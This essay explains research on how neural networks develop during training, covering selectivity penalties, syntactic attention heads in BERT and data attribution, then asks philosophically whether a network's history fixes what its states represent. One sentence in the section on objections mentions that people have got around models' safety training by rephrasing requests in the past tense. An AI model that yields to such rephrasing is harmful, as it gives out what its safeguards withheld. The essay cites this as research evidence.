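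Studies that removed selective neurons from trained networks reached conflicting conclusions about how important those neurons were. Some found little effect on accuracy, while another found that removing many neurons at once led to a different conclusion than removing them one at a time. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that removal can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. They therefore added a penalty for selectivity to the training objective and trained 20 networks with different seeds at each penalty strength.

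| Network and images | Reduction in average selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | By a factor of about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2% |

Rewarding selectivity instead of penalising it lowered accuracy in every network. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the penalty had merely spread the same selectivity over combinations of neurons. Even the most selective combinations they could find became less selective.

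In the Quanta interview, Saphra says that performance improves when one prevents selective neurons from developing. Moderately reducing selectivity did improve ResNet18, but reducing it below about 0.10 lowered accuracy, and ResNet20 never improved. Most of the selectivity was unnecessary, but it was harmful only in ResNet18.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks develop these neurons. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers, which produce the network's answer. Removing selective neurons from the middle layers did more damage early in training than later.

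Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty to the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Networks penalised from the start remained clearly less accurate than normal ones, but those penalised only after one to five epochs did almost as well. They conclude that selective neurons are necessary at first and later survive as remnants. Biderman and colleagues cite this as an example of what researchers miss when they study only finished networks.

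The timing supports the idea of a remnant, but the evidence that the early peak is necessary is weaker. A mild penalty on selectivity from the start made little difference. Networks under a strong penalty slowly recovered if Ranadive and colleagues removed it after the first few epochs. The strong penalty may also have disrupted early training in general. A network guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an error of about 6.9, and at the strength used, an average selectivity of 0.35 would add another 7. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first four epochs also did harm. An equally strong early penalty on an unrelated property would help show whether selectivity itself matters.

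Studying the finished network could have supported part of this conclusion. When Ranadive and colleagues removed neurons from the early and middle layers of fully trained networks, removing the most selective ones did less damage than removing random ones. This suggested that the networks did not rely much on their most selective neurons. But nobody could have used the final weights to discover the early peak in selectivity, or to learn that ResNet18 does better if it develops less selectivity.

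Penalties during training are also limited as evidence, because they produce a different network. A network that does well without selective neurons may classify images in another way, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective neurons.

### Attention heads that follow syntax

BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads follow grammatical relations. In "The bird builds nests", for example, one head may attend from "builds" to its subject, "bird", and another to its object, "nests".

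*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes two 2019 studies of attention heads in fully trained networks. Clark and colleagues showed that some heads pick out grammatical relations, and Voita and colleagues found that removing such heads did more damage than removing others. But across 25 separately trained BERT models, those whose heads followed syntax more closely were not significantly better at grammar or at predicting missing words. Saphra suggests that the models may have differed too little for an effect to appear.

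In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues followed three BERT models during training. About 20,000 steps in, the attention heads suddenly began to follow syntax, and the error fell steeply. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. This order suggests that the grammatical ability depends on the heads, but something else could have caused both changes.

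Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to

total error = prediction error + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

With a positive λ, training suppresses heads that follow syntax, and with a negative λ it promotes them. The researchers also trained networks in which they suppressed the heads only at the beginning. These are the averages for three seeds after 100,000 steps:

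| Heads that follow syntax | Prediction error | BLiMP | GLUE, a set of other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the heads prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, but the suppressed networks still kept about 70% of the ordinary networks' advantage over guessing, which would give a BLiMP score of 0.50. This supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the heads are necessary for grammatical abilities. They acknowledge that the network eventually develops other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty used to suppress the heads is also rather imprecise, because the words most closely related by grammar are often the most useful for predicting a missing word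 for non-grammatical reasons too.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the syntactic heads, the networks began to improve by some other strategy at around step 6,000. Ending the suppression well before then made the syntactic heads form earlier and more strongly than usual, while ending it much later prevented the sudden rise. The worst time to stop was during the change of strategy, which led to poorer networks by every measure. The benefit of stopping at step 3,000 was small and no longer significant after longer training, and the researchers had chosen step 3,000 because it gave the lowest error at step 100,000.

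Voita and colleagues had found signs in a finished network that the syntactic heads matter. The training experiments showed that without these heads grammatical ability develops later, if at all, that another strategy competes with them, and that they can form only during a limited period. None of this was visible in the final weights. But finding out whether an ordinary BERT relies on a particular head to complete a particular sentence still requires intervening on that BERT. Experiments on networks trained with these heads suppressed can't settle the question, because those networks learned to do without them. The research on induction heads is more convincing because it combines training experiments with interventions on the finished network.

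### What a model owes to a training example

Data attribution is the attempt to identify the training examples responsible for a model's behaviour. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse two questions: how a new model trained without a certain example would differ, and how that example affected the model already trained.

A toy model shows why the answers differ. The model is a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example in turn. The examples 4, 0 and 4 take it to 2, then 1, then 2.5. It would have ended at 2 without the first 4, and at 1 without the last. So in this run the first 4 contributed 0.5 and the last contributed 1.5, although the two examples are identical.

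If one retrained the model with the examples in random order, it would end at 2.5, 1.5 or 3, with an average of 2.33. Without one of the 4s, it would end at 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5. Removing either 4 therefore lowers the final value by 0.83 on average.

| | First 4 | Last 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to this run | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average effect on a new run | 0.83 | 0.83 |

We can't tell from the final value of 2.5 that the two examples contributed differently. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) makes the same point about methods that use only a network's final state, since these methods always give identical examples the same value.

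Methods for the retraining question must account for variation between runs. *TRAK* (2023), for instance, averages its scores over several models, each trained on a different random part of the data. Even a perfect method of this kind can't predict an individual run. In the toy model, it would predict 2.33, which none of the three orders produces. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call this remaining error irreducible because it comes from the randomness of training, not the choice of data.

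To answer the question about a particular model, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, which removes this error. They then compute a metagradient, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes as "a gradient taken through the entire training procedure". For each training example, it gives the rate at which the model's output changes as that example counts for more in training. To predict the output if certain examples had been left out of training, one subtracts their rates from the current output.

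Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and repeating the training. For a small image network, the correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the final training stage of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97. The comparison favours their method, since the existing ones were mostly designed to predict an average over training runs. Their method also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so many standard procedures have to be modified first.

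What one needs to know about training depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to leave a text out of the next model needs to know what would happen on retraining. According to *f-INE* (2025), data that seemed unimportant in one run may matter in the next. Averaging over runs can also miss effects, since Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) show in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that an example can greatly change how much a model's outputs vary between runs without changing their average. By contrast, someone who wants to know why an existing model repeats a false claim needs to know about the run that produced it. Both questions are about training, so neither can be answered from the final weights alone.

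### Objections to a science of training

Biderman and colleagues consider four objections, none of which is the argument that the weights determine every output. One objection is that engineering doesn't need a theory, because large experiments and later corrections keep improving models. They reply that without a theory, developers can't anticipate failures, and what works for one size of model may not work for the next.

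Other critics think networks are too complex, or training too random, for any theory to succeed. Biderman and colleagues point to scaling laws, which predict a model's final error from its size and the computing power used to train it. They also note that thermodynamics and genetics make useful statistical predictions about random processes. These examples answer the claim that no theory is possible, but predicting an average error is much easier than predicting which mechanisms a network will develop.

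A newer objection is that AI systems could do the research themselves, and that people needn't understand the results if the models improve. Biderman and colleagues reply that automated research would produce better models faster but wouldn't make their failures easier to foresee. This reply is strongest if the goal is human understanding. Someone who only wants reliable models could accept an automated method that predicts failures well, even if nobody understands why it works.

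The last objection comes from AI safety, where people may not have time to wait for a deeper understanding. Biderman and colleagues accept that corrections after training are often necessary, but blame reliance on them for many recurring failures. For example, people have got around models' safety training by rephrasing a request in the past tense. Such cases show that corrections after training can be fragile, but one would have to compare the two approaches on the same model to learn whether changes to the main training would hold up better.

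### Who can study training?

Lack of access is the practical obstacle to studying how a network was trained. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies that let researchers look inside their models rarely provide checkpoints, and that researchers even more rarely get access to more than one training run of a large model. Pythia and MultiBERTs, the collection that includes the 25 BERT models, are exceptions, but they are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

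Checkpoints alone would not be enough to repeat the experiments on syntax or selectivity, which required training new networks for every condition. Ilyas and Engstrom's method also requires the training data and their exact order. For most widely used models, outside researchers therefore have to rely on the finished network, if they can examine its weights at all, and on what they have learned about how smaller ones develop.

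Developers are in a better position because they can save checkpoints of their own models. Saphra's basic proposal is to repeat any analysis of a finished network on several of its earlier checkpoints, which requires no further training.

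## Does a network's history determine what its internal states represent?

Some philosophers hold that the same internal state could represent one thing in one network and something else, or nothing, in another network with identical weights, because the two have different histories.

Philosophers call whatever does the representing, such as a written word or a pattern of activation, the vehicle, and what it represents the content. The written word "gift" is the same vehicle in English and German, but it means a present in English and poison in German. Interpretability researchers mostly identify vehicles. They can show that a direction in activation space is active for pictures of dogs, and that removing it stops the network from answering "dog". But without a theory of content, they can't settle whether the direction represents "dog" or "anything that looks like a dog", the problem that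 Landau and Keren raised. If the direction is active for a horse that looks like a dog, that is an error only on the first reading.

### Content from selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that carrying information about something can't be enough to represent it, since every effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire. A representation must also be capable of being wrong.

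Teleosemantics explains error through function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why hearts still exist. That makes pumping the heart's function, and a heart that doesn't pump has failed. Similarly, an internal state represents dogs if evolution or learning favoured it because it carried information about dogs. If that state becomes active for a horse, it has failed in the same sense.

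The best-known versions differ in where they locate the function. A frog snaps its tongue at flies, but also at any other small, dark, moving object, and the theories disagree about what the internal state that triggers the snap represents. Millikan (1984) starts from the mechanism that uses the state. Snapping helped earlier frogs only when the object was food, so on her account the state represents food, and snapping at an inedible pellet is a mistake. Neander starts from the mechanism that produces the state. Evolution favoured frogs' visual systems for responding to small, dark, moving things, so on her account the state represents those, and it is correct even for the pellet. Dretske argued in 1988 that a state can also gain content within one lifetime, when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. His version is the easiest to apply to networks, which learn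 but have no biological ancestors.

In all three versions, history is part of what makes a state a representation. Heat hardens clay, but clay that hardened in some other way would be just as hard. According to teleosemantics, representations are more like banknotes, because even a perfect forgery isn't money if the central bank didn't issue it.

### Swampman and the network made by chance

In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him, known as Swampman. *What really lives in the swamp?*, forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, sets out the usual objection to teleosemantics based on this case. Swampman could discuss whether to change careers, weigh up the job market and give thoughtful answers, so he seems to have representations. Since he has no history of selection, the objection goes, teleosemantics must be false.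 Davidson himself concluded that Swampman would have no thoughts.

The neural-network version of Swampman is the earlier pair of networks with identical weights, one trained on dogs and the other produced by a random number generator. Teleosemantics implies that only the trained network's states represent dogs. The randomly generated network is as far-fetched as Swampman, since even with just 100 weights and 256 possible values for each, a given set of weights would come up about once in 10²⁴¹ attempts.

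Exact copies of trained networks, however, are common, because companies run many copies of the same model at once. New hearts have the function of pumping because they descend from hearts that pumped, and a copied network likewise descends from one that training shaped. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly think that when developers build a language model with unchanged weights into a system that also processes images, the system inherits any reference to the world that the model already had. It is less clear whether Dretske's account covers a copied network, because the copy hasn't learned anything itself. One would have to treat it as the same learner running on a different machine.

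The student network that Kitkana and Arora trained is an intermediate case between a copy of its teacher and a network produced by chance. It learned only to match the teacher's outputs on images of noise, and those outputs were unrelated to digits, yet it could then classify handwritten digits. Nothing in the student's own training favoured a state for carrying information about digits, so if its states represent digits, that must be due to the teacher's training.

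The chance network might also gain content later. Shea recognises three processes that can give behaviour a standard of success: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the system's own survival (as explained in Williams 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*). If people kept the chance network only because it recognised dogs, the third process might apply. Its states would then come to represent dogs without any change in its weights.

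### Does Swampman count as evidence?

Millikan replies that science needs categories whose members are alike for a reason. People and birds both have representations because evolution shaped both, which is why we can learn about some animals by studying others. Swampman resembles people only because a philosopher described him that way, so he doesn't belong to the category that cognitive science studies. The LessWrong post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* reports that Papineau replies by comparing teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. Imagining a different liquid that behaves exactly like water doesn't refute that discovery.

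Millikan's reply is less convincing for networks. If two networks have identical weights, there is good reason to expect them to behave alike, and everything researchers learn by testing one will be true of the other. But researchers can't generalise from the chance network to other networks the random number generator produces.

Requiring a history excludes some unwanted cases. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a hypothetical case in which gas particles happen to form "1+1=2" for an instant. If a good match with the facts were enough for meaning, the gas would mean something. But history is not needed to exclude this case. A commenter on the post points out that no mechanism produces or uses the pattern in the gas, whereas Swampman has the same mechanisms as anyone else.

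*What really lives in the swamp?* grants that Swampman can't serve as an example of a system with representations, but defends him as an illustration of how scientific explanations work. It compares him to a physics laboratory that appears in a universe without conscious beings. No such laboratory exists, but quantum mechanics would explain its results as well as it explains ours, so quantum mechanical explanations don't depend on consciousness. Similarly, researchers remove part of an animal's brain to find out whether a task depends on that part, without assuming that the damaged animal is normal.

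Applied to networks, this method gives different results for the two questions Saphra distinguishes. We can explain how a network gets from a picture to the answer "dog" without referring to its history. But if we remove the history, we can no longer explain why the network's states match dogs at all, except as a coincidence. Whether representation needs a history therefore depends partly on which question the concept of representation is supposed to help answer.

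### Accounts that need less history

According to structural-correspondence accounts, a network can represent things much as a map does, through relations among its internal states that match relations among things outside it. For example, neighbouring places correspond to strongly connected cells in a rat's hippocampus, and in some models of navigation, the rat uses these connections to find the shortest route. Researchers have found similar matches in language models for colours, dates and locations.

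Such matches are too easy to find to be sufficient for representation. By pure chance, distances in the activation space of a frog's brain could match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires two conditions on use, which he bases on Shea's work:

- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. If neurons differed slightly in colour, those differences might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to them.
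- **Success relevance:** the system's success must depend on how well the internal relations match the external ones. This excludes the asteroids, which make no difference to whether the frog catches flies.

For causal sensitivity, Williams cites a 2024 experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When asked for the capital of Poland, a language model added a particular vector to its activations to produce the answer "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but in the rest the model responded to a relation between countries and capitals.

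Success relevance reintroduces history because it requires knowing what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams decides between these tasks by asking which outcomes training reinforced. Letting researchers stipulate the task, as Williams notes Harding does, avoids this appeal to history but makes the content depend partly on their choice.

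Functional-role accounts identify a state's content by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to, so they need no history. Churchland's proposal that patterns get their meaning from their similarities to one another is a related account. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) draws on Rapaport's similar view that symbols are grounded through links to other internal symbols, and asks whether reference to the outside world is needed. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that relations among representations can give meaning to words like "and" or "if", but not to words for things.

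Suppose two small networks have exactly the same weights and return the larger of two numbers *a* and *b* by computing ReLU(a − b) + b. One learned to do this with the temperatures of two rooms, the other with the bids of two buyers. The first hidden neuron has the same internal role in both, so internal role alone can't explain why it would represent a difference in temperature in one and a difference in price in the other. An account that includes the network's present surroundings can explain this, but it also implies that the first network's states would immediately represent prices if someone moved it to an auction. On a strict teleosemantic view, they would still represent temperatures until some process favoured them for their new use.

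The accounts therefore disagree about networks with the same weights as one trained to recognise dogs:

| Account | Trained network | Same weights by chance | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleosemantics | Dogs, if training favoured its states for carrying information about dogs | Nothing, at least at first | Dogs, if copies inherit functions |
| Structural correspondence, with success fixed by training | Dogs, if both conditions on use hold | Nothing, at least at first | Dogs, if copies inherit the standard of success |
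| Structural correspondence, with a stipulated task | Dogs, if both conditions on use hold | Same as the trained network | Same as the trained network |
| Functional role inside the network | Whatever that role determines | Same as the trained network | Same as the trained network |

### Can a model trained on text refer to the world?

The question also arises for real networks, such as language models. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns which signals usually follow which. It can eventually send convincing replies, but it can't connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

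Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, arguing that a language model's internal states can refer to the world if they carry information about it and a selection process has given them the function of carrying that information. They don't claim that the models understand anything.

For the first condition, they point out that people's texts carry information about the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have read or heard about it. Williams sees a significant hurdle here, because people often write about things that are absent, false or fictional, so a word is a poor sign that the thing it names is present. But texts can carry information about uranium's properties even when no uranium is nearby, so this objection rules out only the simplest kind of correlation.

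The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar training. If people prefer accurate answers, this training favours internal states that help the model give them. Success then depends on what the world is like, even if the model is never perfectly accurate.

More tentatively, they argue that training on text prediction alone can sometimes be enough. One situation can be described in many ways, so keeping track of the situation can take fewer parameters than memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. It developed directions in its activations that encode whether each square holds the current player's piece, the opponent's or none. When researchers edited the activations to change a piece from "yours"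 to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also accepts teleosemantics as the test, but concludes that states of pretrained models represent statistics of which words occur together, and that later fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. It also argues that a system can understand things without having states directed at the world. The disagreement is therefore about what training selects for, not whether the models are competent.

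### What did training select for?

In ordinary cases, predicting text, satisfying raters and being right all call for the same answer. One has to look at cases where they differ. Suppose that writers often link Australia with Sydney although raters know that the capital is Canberra, and that Poland moved its capital to Kraków before training without writers or raters hearing of it:

| Question | Most likely in text | What raters believe | What is true |
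|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| Capital of Poland | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kraków |

Text prediction rewards the answers in the first column, and training on human ratings rewards those in the second. Neither rewards "Kraków". The comparison with the frog also supports the workshop paper. Snapping survived because it got frogs food, and a pellet that looks like a fly doesn't feed a frog. In training on human ratings, however, the immediate cause of the reward is the rater's belief. A false answer that the rater believes earns the same reward as a true one, and a true answer that the rater rejects earns less.

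This doesn't rule out reference to the world. Raters' beliefs about capitals are mostly true because people learn them from reliable sources, so the facts also help explain which states training favoured. Millikan and Neander disagree about the frog for a similar reason. A dark speck and a fly belong to the same causal chain, and a theory needs a way to determine which of them the frog's state represents. The workshop paper's conclusion is also weaker where raters' opinions play no part, as when developers reward a program for passing its tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about recent models that control robots, whose training favours states that help them achieve a result in the physical world.

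The claim about pretrained models has a different weakness. Even if the training objective concerns only text, an internal state can help meet it by carrying information about something else. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. Evolution similarly favours survival and reproduction, but this doesn't mean that every state in an animal's brain represents survival. Williams accordingly thinks that text prediction is the standard of success for a pretrained model, but that the model might meet it by using a structure that matches the world.

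The Othello-GPT experiment also leaves open whether the network's internal state is about a board or about the text. The list of moves determines the position on the board, so a state that encodes the position also encodes a property of the list. Training would have produced the same state from the same lists even if a program had generated them and no board had ever existed. The experiment does show that the network uses more than simple statistics of which moves occur together.

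Training also may not select for states that match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of such networks may be partly or wholly "alien". A state could instead carry information about some combination of writing style, topic and likely truth that is useful for predicting text.

### Does gradient descent count as selection?

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ and leave different numbers of descendants. Gradient descent adjusts a single network rather than trying out variants and keeping the best, so ordinary training isn't selection if selection requires competing variants.

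Teleosemantics may not need variants, though. What it needs is that a state exists, or has its present influence, because of what it carried information about. Gradient descent can meet this requirement. Suppose a neuron's activation *f* is 1 or 0 and reaches the output through a weight *w*. The target *t* is 1 for dogs and −1 for other animals, and the error is half the squared difference between output and target. Each step then changes the weight by

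Δw = η(t − wf)f

where η is the learning rate. If 90% of the pictures that activate the neuron show dogs, *w* settles near 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If only half of them do, it settles near zero. The neuron has a strong influence on the output because its activity used to coincide with dogs, which is the kind of explanation that Dretske's account requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière also count learning within an individual as a form of selection.

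This argument doesn't apply to everything in a trained network. Some weights keep much of their random starting value, and a neuron that is never active doesn't learn at all. Other structures may be remnants of early training, as Ranadive and colleagues concluded about some neurons that respond mainly to one class. Whether a remnant still has its old function depends on how recent the selection has to be, and philosophers of biology disagree about that. So even if gradient descent counts as selection, one has to show for each state that training favoured it, and why.

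### What interpretability can decide

Experiments on a finished network can test several of these theories' conditions. Probes can show that the activations contain information about a property, and interventions can show whether the network uses it. Interventions are therefore good evidence about causal sensitivity, which both teleosemantics and structural-correspondence accounts require in some form.

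Williams also proposes a test for whether a model relies on a match between its internal geometry and the world or between that geometry and the statistics of text. Researchers would adjust the geometry of a layer to match actual pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then separately adjust it to match the pairs that most often occur together in text, such as Australia and Sydney. The adjustment that improves performance more would indicate which match the model relies on. Performance means predicting probable text for a pretrained model, and giving correct answers for a model trained on ratings.

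An experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues in 2023 comes close to this. They shifted two language models' activations for a city away from the values that a probe associated with its true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out two limitations. The researchers didn't test a match with text statistics for comparison, and they counted correct answers although both models had been trained only to predict text.

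No experiment of this kind can distinguish a trained network from one that got the same weights by chance. To learn what training favoured, researchers have to study the training process. For example, they could train a model on texts that state certain facts correctly, then reward it according to the judgments of raters who believe the opposite. If the same internal states still encoded the facts while other states came to predict the raters' opinions, the claim that fine-tuning redirects the model's representations towards human beliefs would be too simple.

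Even complete knowledge of the weights and the training wouldn't tell us which theory of content is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the best theory for networks may differ substantially from the best one for animals. They still expect it to identify the vehicles (the internal states that carry content), predict the effects of interventions, distinguish content from mere correlation and explain how a state can be wrong. We can do the first two from the weights alone. Explaining error is harder without the training history, because the weights don't determine what the network should have answered.
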